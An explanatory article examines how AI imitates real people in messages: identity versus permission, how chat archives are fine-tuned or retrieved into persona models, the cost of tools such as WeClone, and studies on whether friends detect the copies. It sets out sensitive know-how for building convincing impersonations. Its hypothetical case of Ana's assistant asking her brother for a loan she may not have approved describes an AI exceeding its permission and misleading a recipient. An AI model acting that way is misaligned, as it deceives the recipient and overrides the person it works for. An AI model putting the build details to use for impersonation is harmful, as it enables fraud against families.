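# Identity, permission and provenance when AI accounts impersonate real people online

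## What counts as AI impersonation of a real person

AI impersonation of a real person happens when software writes messages that appear under a real person's name and recipients believe that person wrote them. The software is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some people use it to try to steal money, while others use it to get through the named person's inbox with her full agreement, and the messages can look exactly alike.

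Suppose Ben gets a message in his sister Ana's name asking, "Can you lend me 400 euros until Friday?" Four different things may have happened.

- (A) A stranger has opened a new account with Ana's name and photo, and a language model writes the messages.
- (B) The message comes from Ana's own account, but a thief has taken it over and locked her out. Again a model does the writing.
- (C) The message comes from Ana's own account, and she still holds it. She has connected an AI assistant and allowed it to answer for her. Ben had asked how she was. The assistant had access to messages showing that her rent was due and that her salary would arrive on Friday, and it replied with the request.
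- (D) The message comes from a chatbot with an open label on its profile: this is software playing Ana.

In each case, Ana is the impersonated person and Ben is the recipient. The operator is whoever runs the software, which in C is Ana herself.

In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2026) describes a real case of impersonation from October 2026. Friendly emails came from a Gmail address in the name of the best-selling author David Epstein, and the replies read more and more like a chatbot's. Epstein's office confirmed that he had not sent them and said that numerous other authors had received similar emails.

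### Three questions about one message

"Is this really Ana?" combines three questions. Identity is about who controls the account. Permission is about whether Ana allowed software to write in her name. Provenance is about what produced the words and what changed them before they reached Ben.

| Situation | Identity: who controls the account? | Permission: did Ana allow this? | Provenance: what produced the words? |
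|---|---|---|---|
| A. New account in her name | The stranger | No | A model, and Ben does not know it |
| B. Her own account after a takeover | The thief | No | A model, and Ben does not know it |
| C. Her own account, with her assistant | Ana | Yes for replies, perhaps not for borrowing money | A model, and Ben does not know it |
| D. Labelled chatbot | The bot's operator, who may or may not be Ana | Unclear from the label | A model, and Ben knows it |

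The copied account and the stolen one count as impersonation under any definition. Under the definition above, the assistant also counts for as long as Ben believes its words are Ana's. Ana meant no harm, but Ben is about to lend money because of a request his sister may never have seen. The labelled chatbot does not count while the label stays attached. Once somebody forwards its message as a screenshot without the label, Ben is no better off than he would be with a copied account.

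A scammer who invents a person falls outside the definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write life stories for fake investment experts. Scammers in the operation often pasted in messages from their targets and asked the model to continue the conversation in character. These targets can lose as much as the targets of an impersonator, but no real person is being impersonated. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) points out that when the supposed sender is real, the fraud has a second victim, the person whose style and name the operator borrowed.

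### What logging in proves

Logging in to an account proves less about who someone is than most people assume. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication, the check behind a login, as proof that someone possesses and controls the "authenticators" tied to an account, such as a password, a phone that receives codes or a cryptographic key. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's requirements for logging in to government services, adds that a successful check gives the service reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one who came before. The check doesn't connect the visitor to a passport or a particular person, and NIST notes that the service might not know the real-life person behind a digital identity.

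The copied account uses Ana's name, but the stranger logs in with his own password and phone and passes every check. He should pass, because he is the account's rightful holder as far as the service can tell.

In an account takeover, a criminal obtains the secrets that control a real person's account. Fox News' *Google general counsel explains AI-powered phishing rise* describes a common trick on WhatsApp. The victim gets a message claiming that a verification code was sent to her by mistake and asking her to forward it. The code is in fact the registration code for her own number. With it, the criminal may be able to register her number on another phone, lock her out with a new PIN and start writing to her family. Her relatives then see the right name and photo, and the criminal's request appears below years of real conversation, even though someone else is now using her account. NIST uses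 a separate term, "authenticity", for the property that data came from its purported source. A login can therefore pass authentication even when the message that follows lacks authenticity.

Ana logged in properly and let the software assistant use her access, so nothing was stolen. Temoshok and colleagues write that their protections are meant to prevent the theft of login secrets and do not cover a user who discloses them willingly, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. Unless the assistant enters by a separate, marked route, the service may have little evidence to distinguish Ana's typing from the assistant's.

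### What Ana allowed

Permission can be broad or narrow. Ana may let an assistant read her messages, draft replies, send them, or send them on any subject, including money, and agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the next. In the example, she let it answer messages, but it is unclear, perhaps even to her, whether that covered borrowing 400 euros from her brother.

She may also have misjudged what kind of assistant she was getting. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "personalized" agents, which are tools customised for their user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user's own voice and reasoning in conversation. A personalized assistant could write to Ben as a secretary would, "This is Ana's assistant. She is short until Friday," while a personal one would write as Ana, using "I".

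Even if his sister gave the assistant clear and generous permission, Ben can't see it. He has never heard of the assistant, so he assumes she thought about the request and decided to send it. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for "persona skills", reusable sets of instructions that software distils from someone's past interactions and that other AI agents can load. Recipients may attribute the resulting replies to the person, or take them as her intent. Because a persona skill is portable, it can also be used beyond what she permitted when she made it. The paper's benchmark uses 50 simulated people, so it measures what such software can do, not the number of real victims.

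Ana also cannot give permission on Ben's behalf, though her stored messages include his side of their conversations. Wellyanto and colleagues worked with one man's messages from 2013 to 2024, and he had sent only 38.9 percent of them. When OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read and send a user's Apple Messages, critics likewise pointed out that the user's correspondents had never agreed.

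A label does not determine whether an account counts as impersonation either. In 2016 a researcher at MIT put a bot called DeepDrumpf on Twitter to imitate Donald Trump's tweets. It was satire, and people could recognise it as such without Trump's consent. But a chatbot labelled as Ana might come from Ana, from a company she has a contract with or from a former boyfriend, and all three can accurately use the same label. Ben can learn from it that he is talking to software, but not whether Ana agreed.

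### What produced the words

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Its developers adjust it using enormous amounts of text until its predictions are good. To write a reply, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The text that comes before the reply affects which words are likely. If it includes a few hundred of Ana's messages, the reply is more likely to use her nickname for Ben than "Dear Ben", and likely to leave out full stops as she does. The calculation does not include a check on whether Ana needs 400 euros.

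A message's provenance alone does not show whether its sender is an impostor. Ana might have a chatbot correct the spelling in her request, translate it, or draft it for her to read and approve. The request is still hers, even though a machine produced some or all of the words. A thief who types every word himself is still impersonating her. Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these. According to OpenAI, the majority of scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks such as translation. A tool that told Ben when AI had helped write a message would flag many honest messages and miss some of the worst ones.

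### Text compared with a cloned voice or face

Voice clones imitate how a person sounds, and deepfake videos imitate how she looks and moves. Both leave a detailed recording in which a listener or a detection program may find a flaw. Ana's request is a text of only eight words. Iofinova and colleagues argue that many emails and tweets are too short for statistical analysis. Short texts are also hard to watermark, because a watermark is a statistical pattern put into generated text so that software can later recognise it. Ben can judge the request by its wording and punctuation, perhaps a shared memory, and the account itself. He has no reason to find a short text suspicious, since his sister would normally ask that way.

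A personal model (a language model set up to reply as one particular person) can write a script that a cloned voice then speaks, but the law tends to treat the two kinds of imitation separately. The European Union's AI Act limits its definition of a deepfake to images, audio and video, so a text message in Ana's name is not a deepfake under the Act.

### What AI adds to an old fraud

People impersonated each other by text long before language models could. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites the murder cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators.

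Friends can also impersonate each other rather well. Wellyanto and colleagues had thirty people play a guessing game in groups of three who knew each other well. One player chatted by text for up to ten minutes with the other two, one of whom behaved naturally while the other pretended to be him. The first player had to pick the genuine one. The pretenders won 13 of the 30 games. A flawless imitator would win about half, because the guesser could only choose at random, so these pretenders did close to as well as possible, though thirty games leave a wide margin of error. If AI changes the problem, it will probably be because software is easier to find than a close friend willing to defraud Ben, rather than because it fools people more thoroughly than a close friend could.

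It is also cheap. The same researchers built an AI imitation of one of themselves without training any model, using a commercial model that cost 3.9 cents per call. The system sent about 14 messages in a typical game, which would cost roughly 55 cents if each message took one call. An operator who wants to avoid a company's oversight can use a freely downloadable model instead. Iofinova and colleagues ran one on a laptop, where it took about 20 seconds to write a 200-word email. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), professionals who deal with abuse on online platforms said that running a scam with generative AI can be easier and faster than doing it by hand, and that the volume of harmful content has risen in every area they work in.

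A human impostor can also answer only one chat at a time. In one round of the Illinois experiment, the real man had to alternate between two chats, while a separate copy of the software served each game. The same arrangement works for two hundred chats, at two hundred times the price of one. Language is also less of a barrier for software. OpenAI found a scam network using ChatGPT to translate and generate conversations with targets on WhatsApp and Telegram.

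The most important change for Ana is that an impersonator can use her own past words. A thief who got into her stored messages would once have had to read them, and few would have read ten years of family chat. Software can now search them in about a second and give the model the relevant ones, or an operator can train a model on them. Iofinova and colleagues tried something close to Ben's case. They trained models on the emails of two employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public, and asked each model to tell a friend about a broken phone and request a loan for a new one. The message in the style of "Jeff" was curt and mentioned being "in a bit of a bind", while the one in the style of "Kay" included a long apology and mentioned having "about enough money to buy a beeper".

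Tverdov (2026), in *Аккаунт настоящий, а собеседник другой* ("The account is real, but the person you are talking to is someone else"), reports a Russian technology editor's warning about hacked messenger accounts. A model given the owner's old messages can copy their typical words, sentence length and punctuation, and more messages make the copy more convincing. The editor describes this as a possibility and does not cite a particular theft.

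Gupta and Ishihara found some evidence on the other side. They gave six recent models sample product reviews by 100 authors and asked for new text in the same style, using both a plain prompt that a criminal might write with little effort and a more detailed one. Most of the models imitated most authors poorly, by a computed measure of stylistic similarity. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did well partly by copying whole sentences from the samples. These results are somewhat reassuring about copied accounts, where the impersonator relies heavily on the writing to persuade people. They are less reassuring about takeovers, because Ben sees the real account and may not examine the writing style closely.

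Nobody knows how often AI impersonation of real people happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in a passage about voice clones and deepfakes, mentions documented cases of people paying impostors who posed as a loved one. It finds that reported incidents are rising, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited.

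## How a chat archive becomes a model that replies as its owner

Suppose Ana has ten years of messages on her laptop and wants software to answer some new ones as she would. She can train a model on this chat archive, which changes the numbers inside the model until replies like hers become its most likely output. Or she can leave the model as it is and have software look up relevant old messages whenever somebody writes to her. The most convincing systems in the published studies do both.

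### Turning messages into examples

An archive first needs a lot of cleaning. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the researchers, and collected 434,085 of his messages from six platforms, including iMessage, Facebook Messenger and Tinder. They put dates and names into one format, removed links, pictures and automatic notices such as delivery updates, and replaced people's names with codes. The dating apps had supplied only his half of each chat. He also removed sensitive conversations by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died.

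The remaining messages form one long stream with nothing to mark where a conversation ends, so researchers split it wherever there is a long enough pause. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton study of models that imitate particular people, split it at gaps of more than six hours. If Ben asks a question at eleven at night and Ana answers at seven the next morning, her answer ends up in a different conversation from his question. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's messages. It joined messages that the same person sent within two minutes of each other and paired a message with its reply only if the reply came within five minutes, so a slower answer from Ana would be separated from its question.

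Each conversation then gives several training examples. Each example has a context, which is the conversation up to some point, and a target, which is what the person wrote next. If Ben asked whether Ana was coming on Sunday and she wrote "depends, is mum cooking", his question is the context and her reply is the target. In Shi and colleagues' largest training sets, the context averaged about 570 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the target about 20. Much of the context is other people's writing, and the Princeton researchers left out anyone who had not consented.

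Researchers also filter the examples. Shi and colleagues dropped repetitive phrases, very long messages and exchanges in which one side did nearly all the talking. Guo and colleagues dropped bare acknowledgements and placeholders for photos. Filtering makes the training material richer, but it can also remove part of how the owner writes, for example if Ana answers half of her messages with "ok".

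Emails need different treatment because many of them aren't replies. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built *Panza*, an email assistant that runs on the user's own computer. For each old email, they had a language model write an instruction that could have led to it, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday." The instruction then serves as the context and the real email as the target.

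### Training on the person's replies

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, here a person's own replies. Write x for the context and y for Ana's actual reply, which consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of her whole reply is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

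Say her reply was "obviously lol", and treat each word as one token. An untrained model might give "obviously" a probability of 1 percent as an opening and "lol" a probability of 2 percent after it, which makes 0.02 percent for the reply. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it calculates its predictions, so that this probability rises. If the two figures become 10 and 30 percent, the reply is at 3 percent, 150 times as likely as before. The training program does this for all the examples together, by looking for weights that make the sum of log p(y | x) over the whole set as large as possible. (The logarithm turns long products of tiny numbers into sums, which computers handle better.)

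This objective rewards only the words that Ana wrote. If she often turned down invitations with "can't, working late", the trained model will tend to give the same reply, whether or not she is working late tonight.

### Low-rank adaptation

The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and changing all of them is expensive. According to Nicolicioiu and colleagues, training every weight of a model with seven billion of them takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. Most personal models therefore use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training produces only a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

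W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 4, which Guo and colleagues used, B has 4,096 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W, but training only has to find the values in B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of these values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, which here is 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768, or about 0.2 percent of the full matrix. Shi and colleagues used rank 8, which doubles the count to 65,536.

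The saving limits what training can change, since a rank-4 correction can alter the matrix in only four independent directions. For chat, this limit seems to do little harm and may even help. Shi and colleagues observed that models jumped between topics more often after full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, and Guo and colleagues found that it made their model substantially worse. A likely reason is that the frozen weights preserve the general ability to hold a conversation, which training on a few thousand short replies could easily damage.

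In Panza, by contrast, full fine-tuning did better than plain low-rank adaptation. The best of the less resource-intensive methods added a second correction that changes scattered individual weights. This may be because an email assistant with a clear instruction has less opportunity to stray from its task than a chatbot does.

### Looking up old messages

With retrieval, software finds relevant old messages before the model replies and places them in the prompt, the text that the model continues. This does not change the model's weights.

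The search compares meanings as well as words. A separate program, an embedding model, turns every stored piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b, a·b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The message "Are you free to eat tonight?" can therefore retrieve an old "dinner at mine?", although the two share no words. Guo and colleagues took the five closest memories and discarded any that scored below 0.35.

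Wellyanto and colleagues used only retrieval and a long prompt. They cut the archive into chunks of 500 tokens, and for every reply the software fetched the 50 chunks closest to the current chat. The full prompt came to about 31,000 tokens, some 25,000 of them from old messages. The rest held instructions, the running conversation, the results of a 120-question personality test, notes on the man's writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography that he had written in an hour. The researchers did not try other chunk sizes or numbers of chunks, so tuning these might improve the results.

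Similarity search finds the old message that most resembles Ben's question, but that message may be out of date or make no sense without the forty messages around it. Shi and colleagues often ran into this problem and built a memory with three levels. A language model first summarises each conversation, then combines related summaries, for example everything about one tournament, and finally writes broad headings such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". When a new message comes in, a second model reads all the headings, opens the ones that seem relevant, follows them to the details and passes on up to seven memories.

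To see whether this helped, the researchers had people chat with the models and rate how human their partner seemed, from 1 to 7. On personal topics such as a favourite holiday, the trained model scored 3.50 without any memory, 3.94 with a plain similarity search and 4.17 with the three-level memory. On general topics such as pineapple on pizza, the three-level memory lowered the score slightly, from 3.48 to 3.19. Most of these averages have a standard error of around 0.3, and the plain search's is larger. Having some memory probably helps with personal questions, but the three-level memory's advantage over the plain search is too small to be sure of.

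### Why training carries style and retrieval carries facts

Guo and colleagues asked several versions of their system, "What kinds of movies or TV shows do you usually like?" The version with training alone answered, "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?", which sounds like a text message but could come from almost anyone. The version with retrieval alone named a specific favourite ("I'm really into stuff like The Lord of the Rings") but in a more generic voice. The version with both replied, "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar. How about you?"

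The last reply sounds the most like a person, but it may not be the most accurate. The retrieval-only model had said that it mostly liked action and fantasy, and the two replies are unlikely to both be right. The models' answers to another question, about big and small cities, can be checked against the volunteer's, which was big cities. The trained model didn't choose: "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?" It agreed with the volunteer, calling small cities too slow, only after the researchers added a memory system.

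Training on the archive teaches the model Ana's style better than her rarely stated opinions, which are better supplied by retrieval. If she never uses full stops, nearly every training example pushes the weights in the same direction. Her opinion of small cities may come up twice in ten years, and two examples among thousands barely move the weights. Retrieval can give the model those two messages when they are relevant, but the model still has the tendencies of its general training. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1, given sample chats to imitate, wrote overly polished and professional replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked up the abbreviations and emojis, but its replies were too enthusiastic to be convincing.

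Panza tested what training adds by having models trained on different people's emails each write from everyone's instructions. All the models matched the wording of the real emails about equally well, so each could carry out any instruction. On a measure of how closely the overall pattern of the writing matched, each model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 for its own person and close to zero for anyone else. Training had therefore mostly changed the manner of writing.

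Combining training with retrieval takes some care. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave old emails to a trained model, it reused them too heavily, producing new emails that sounded right but had the wrong content. They fixed this by also including retrieved emails during training, some of them irrelevant, so the model got better at ignoring what didn't fit. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, people who knew the volunteer preferred the combined system to training alone in 61 percent of pairings and to retrieval alone in 69 percent. With only one volunteer and seven judges, the ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact percentages.

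### How much text it takes

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models for seven people on 25 to 150 emails each and scored the results with two metrics. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a generated email shares with the real one, and MAUVE compares the statistical pattern of generated texts with that of genuine ones. With 25 emails, BLEU already reached 90 percent of its full-archive score, and by 75 to 100 emails it matched that score. MAUVE, which is closer to what people mean by style, reached about 85 percent quickly but took longer to level off.

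They then showed emails to people who knew the supposed authors and asked which ones looked suspicious. Out of 25 emails of each kind, the judges suspected six genuine ones, seven from models trained on most of an author's mail, eight from models trained on only 75 emails, and 16 from a model with no personal training. The results varied a lot between authors. For one author, the judge suspected all five emails from the model trained on most of that author's mail, while for two others the judges suspected none.

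In another Panza test, participants matched emails to the models that had written them, including two that imitated people the participants knew. They identified these two correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and when they were wrong, they mostly mistook one for the other. The two people imitated in each group also knew each other, and acquaintances may well write alike.

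Seventy-five emails can be enough when an instruction specifies the content and the model only has to match the person's voice. Chat is harder because the model also has to work out what to say. Shi and colleagues found that a model trained on 500 replies, with the three-level memory, did about as well as the best model they had only prompted. The average rating rose from 2.97 with 500 examples to 3.43 with 4,000 and 3.75 with about 13,000. Chat replies are also much shorter than emails, so 500 of them may contain less of a person's writing than 75 emails do.

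Adding older messages eventually stops improving the model's replies. Guo and colleagues gave their best system the latest year of a volunteer's archive, then added earlier years one at a time, up to ten. The system's replies matched the volunteer's real ones more closely with each added year until about the eighth, when the improvement levelled off, with a slight decline at the end. The researchers suspect that the oldest messages reflect habits the volunteer has since dropped. They measured the match by word overlap and tested only one person, so eight years is hardly a general rule.

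People also adjust their writing to the reader. Ana writes differently to Ben than to her boss, and a model trained on all her messages may blend the two styles. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, tried to correct for this. Their system tracked which words an author used especially with one contact, and how that changed over time, then gave these hints and retrieved emails to a recent commercial model. On 216 test emails from eight Enron employees, its replies were somewhat closer to the real ones than those produced with plain retrieval. But when the researchers switched off the system's parts one at a time, they could not show that any single part reliably improved the style. It is therefore unclear whether a model gains much from a separate record of how someone writes to each contact.

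### What it costs

Shi and colleagues put the computing cost of a personal model at less than five dollars. Training Panza usually took under an hour and could be done on a free online service. Iofinova and colleagues estimate that training takes a few hours on a graphics card that sold for about 1,200 dollars. The prompt-only system needs no training, but each reply adds to the cost. At 3.9 cents per call, about 128 replies cost as much as a five-dollar training run.

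For most people, the messages are harder to get than the money to train a model on them. Ana already has her own messages, but anyone else would need access to one of her accounts, a leaked copy, or enough of her public writing.

### From hobby projects to ready-made tools

Hobbyists built such models before most of these studies appeared. In April 2023, *Replacing my best friends with an LLM* (Miller, 2023) described a model that a programmer had built from 488,000 messages in a group chat with his five best friends from college. He split the history at four-hour gaps and trained LLaMA 7B, a model Meta had released to researchers that year. A single model generated the messages of all the friends. It ran for a few hours on rented hardware that cost a few dollars an hour.

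Miller had planned to add a searchable memory but found that he didn't need one, because his model could already recall who was dating whom and the name of the friends' college landlord. This suggests that training can teach a model facts as well as style. Old friends mention the same few people again and again, and a model can learn a fact that comes up hundreds of times much as it learns a habit of punctuation.

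The open-source project *WeClone* now packages what Miller assembled by hand, covering every step from exported chats to a working bot. It added Telegram as a source in July 2025. By default it trains a seven-billion-weight model by low-rank adaptation, which takes about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, or about 6 in a compressed version. Its developers call the results at this size average and recommend models at least twice as large. AlternativeTo lists *WeClone* with 17,888 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest but are a poor measure of how many people have trained a copy of anyone.

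WeClone removes phone numbers, card numbers and similar details before training, although its developers warn that the filter can miss some. They also tell users to get permission from the people in the data and to state at the start of each conversation that the replies come from a bot. These are requests in a text file, and someone who runs the software on their own computer can ignore them.

### Where the imitation breaks

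The trained models in the Princeton study sometimes changed the subject or their opinion in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which people respond to things outside the chat. If Ana writes "omg the noise" because a lorry has just gone past, the archive keeps her message but has no record of the lorry. A model trained on many such examples will produce remarks with no visible cause.

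Archives also contain a lot of planning. The blog post *The Logistics Gap* describes two models, each trained on one side of a long correspondence between two people, about 32,600 messages after filtering. When the models wrote to each other, all five conversations lapsed into arrangements, talk of being tired, or repetition within fifteen turns. In one conversation, the models kept announcing that they were at the door or out by the car, and one produced a stray line from the messaging app, "You have 4 new notifications." The post cites similar results from several other hobbyists, including one whose model had his colleagues endlessly rescheduling meetings.

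A chat with a real person would probably stay coherent for longer than a chat between two models, because the person can steer it. Being best at logistics does not much limit a model used for impersonation, since a request to borrow 400 euros until Friday is the kind of short, practical message that fills these archives.

Prompted models have the opposite problem and tend to overdo a person's style. People who chatted with Wellyanto and colleagues' system noticed too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" three times. One friend recognised the phrase "let's gooooo" but said that the real man saves it for the end of a conversation. The prompt listed his habits and forbade repeated messages, but the ban did not work, and a list of habits doesn't show how rarely a person uses them.

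Models can bring up stored facts where they don't belong or fail to use them where they would help. Shi and colleagues saw models, especially smaller ones, force a stored memory into an unrelated conversation. In the Illinois study, the software seldom invented facts but also seldom used the ones it had. In one game it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason. In another, the real man mentioned New Orleans, and the friend judging the game recognised him because they had once been there together. The software had the same message in its prompt but did not use it. Models without a memory invent facts instead. One of the Princeton models wrote that it had bought and sold an expensive camera. The person chatting with it could not remember the owner having any interest in photography, but still decided that the partner was human.

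Several of these tests used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer ones may well avoid the clumsier mistakes. But even a better model cannot recover information that the archive never contained. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a range of models imitated real people in social media posts and private conversations, and characters in novels. The models were best at matching vocabulary and opinions and worst at matching tone and recalling what the person had said before. They also imitated the fictional characters better than the real people.

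### Sounding like Ana and deciding like Ana

A model can write like Ana and still make different choices than she would. Researchers have studied this mainly with "digital twins", models that answer survey questions in place of a particular person.

Some of the results look excellent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins, built from interviews and surveys, that reproduced people's answers to a large American survey 86 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. On Twin-2K-500, a public collection with more than 500 answers from each of some 2,000 people, twins reached 71.7 percent accuracy, or 87.7 percent of the human benchmark. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that people don't answer the same questions identically two weeks later, so researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own. The two Twin-2K-500 figures therefore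 imply that the people matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same group of people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, in line with the earlier results. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only basic facts such as age, education and political party, so the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

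The explanation is that this kind of accuracy measures the distance between two answers as a share of the whole scale. Suppose most people answer 4, 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A program that always answers 5 is at most one point off for these people, so it scores at least 0.83 each time, even though it has no information about anyone. Correlation is a stricter measure for this purpose, because it shows whether the twins of people with unusually high answers also give high answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The model with only basic facts reached 0.145, so the personal answers helped a little.

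*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Accuracy was around 70 percent, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. The twins' choices were also more sensible than people's. In a classic test of how people weigh the risks of a vaccine, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins did, depending on the model. More information about a person's character did improve predictions of personality, so the limit may not be fixed.

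*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaire results from text they had written, which is closer to a chat archive than a survey is. Many predictions stayed close to the average person's results. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits. The difficulty may partly be that knowing someone's character is different from knowing how she makes decisions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) distinguishes traits from "decision policies" in this way and argues that interviews bring out only the traits. A model may have ample evidence that Ana is generous and worries about money, but still have no basis for predicting when she would ask her brother for a loan.

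This hardly matters to a thief, who has already decided to ask for 400 euros and needs the model only for the wording, the part it does well. It matters more for Ana's own assistant, which may have to choose for her whether to ask at all.

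## Whether people who know the person can tell

In three experiments, researchers tested whether people could tell real messages from someone they knew from AI imitations. On the whole, the participants seem to have done a little better than chance against the best imitations. They also mistook many genuine messages for fakes.

### Three minutes with a friend or a copy

Shi and colleagues recruited 114 people who knew one of 12 impersonated people, some as a casual acquaintance and some as a sibling or close friend. In each chat, participants got a topic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether college was worth it, and exchanged messages for three minutes with either the person they knew or a model imitating that person. The model's replies appeared at the person's usual typing speed, with random pauses. Participants then rated their partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely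 human"), gave reasons, and learned whether it was the person or the model before the next chat.

A system passed a chat if the participant took it for the real person. The best model, which combined training on the person's messages with a searchable memory, passed 44.44 percent of its 108 chats. The best model that the researchers only prompted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25.00 percent, and GPT-4o passed about 5 percent. The real people passed only 70.53 percent of their 285 chats.

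In 84 chats, participants mistook somebody they knew for a machine. A perfect copy would therefore have scored about 70 percent rather than 100, which makes 44 percent a better result than it first appears. The gap between 44 and 70 is still much too large to be due to sampling chance.

The human figure also means that a single judgment is weak evidence. Suppose that half of Ben's chats are with Ana and half are with the best model, and that he judges as well as these participants did. He gets 70.53 percent of the real chats right and 55.56 percent of the fake ones, or 63 percent overall. When he decides he is talking to Ana, he is right about 61 percent of the time. Now suppose that only one chat in a hundred is fake and that he stays just as suspicious. About 98 percent of the chats he calls fake would then be with his real sister. In ordinary life he would surely suspect far fewer chats,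 but he would also miss more impostors.

Before the chats, participants reported how close they were to the impersonated person, from strangers to close family, and how often the two texted. Closeness did not significantly predict who would spot the model, but texting frequency did. Friends and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. This makes sense, because someone who has lunch with a friend every Sunday may know her voice and temper well but not whether she uses full stops in her texts.

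Experience with AI chat assistants was the only other significant predictor, and it is less certain to hold elsewhere. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people chat with a human stranger and a machine at the same time and pick the human. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who did well. In the Princeton experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every chat, but their accuracy did not detectably change from one round to the next.

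Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suspect that a broader group would have been easier to fool, though they did not test one. For some of the impersonated people, only two participants gave ratings.

### Friends and strangers ranking the same replies

If closeness didn't predict success, knowing someone may not help at all. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing friends with strangers. Seven of their judges had been friends with one volunteer for at least three years, and none were immediate relatives. The other five were strangers who received only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

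The researchers used 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked for opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading the news. For each question, a judge saw six replies in random order, one from the volunteer and five from different versions of a personal model. The judge ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one.

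The main result is a selection rate, which counts only first places. If C(m) is the number of times that judges ranked source m first, then

selection rate of m = C(m) / (sum of C over all six sources)

If three of the seven friends rank the real reply first for a question, its selection rate for that question is 3/7, or 43 percent. Random ranking would give each source a rate of about 17 percent, so a source can have the highest rate without winning a majority.

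The friends selected the volunteer's real replies at the highest rate, and preferred them to the best model's in a direct comparison (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce so clear a result about six times in a thousand). The strangers preferred one of the models to the volunteer. That model had a memory of the volunteer's messages but no training on them, and the friends ranked this type last. The strangers had no way to notice that its generic voice was unlike the volunteer's.

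Passing as a particular person is different from passing as human. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) draws this distinction and adds that "a stranger, a colleague, and a spouse are different instruments" for measuring an imitation. A model can do well with one of them and badly with another, so a pass rate means little without a description of the judges.

The panel was only seven friends of a single volunteer, so one unusually observant friend could noticeably shift the outcome. The p-values also make the result look firmer than it is, because the tests treat every comparison as separate evidence even though sixty rankings by one friend all share that friend's habits and blind spots.

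The task also differed from Ben's. The friends judged single replies and could not ask anything further. But they knew that one of the six replies was genuine and could compare them, while Ben gets one message and has nothing to compare it with.

### A copy against a human impostor

Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether software imitates a man better than his own friends do. To get a baseline without software, they used the all-human guessing game described earlier. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 games. They were still fairly sure of their guesses, with average confidence of 86 percent when they were right and 72 percent when they were wrong.

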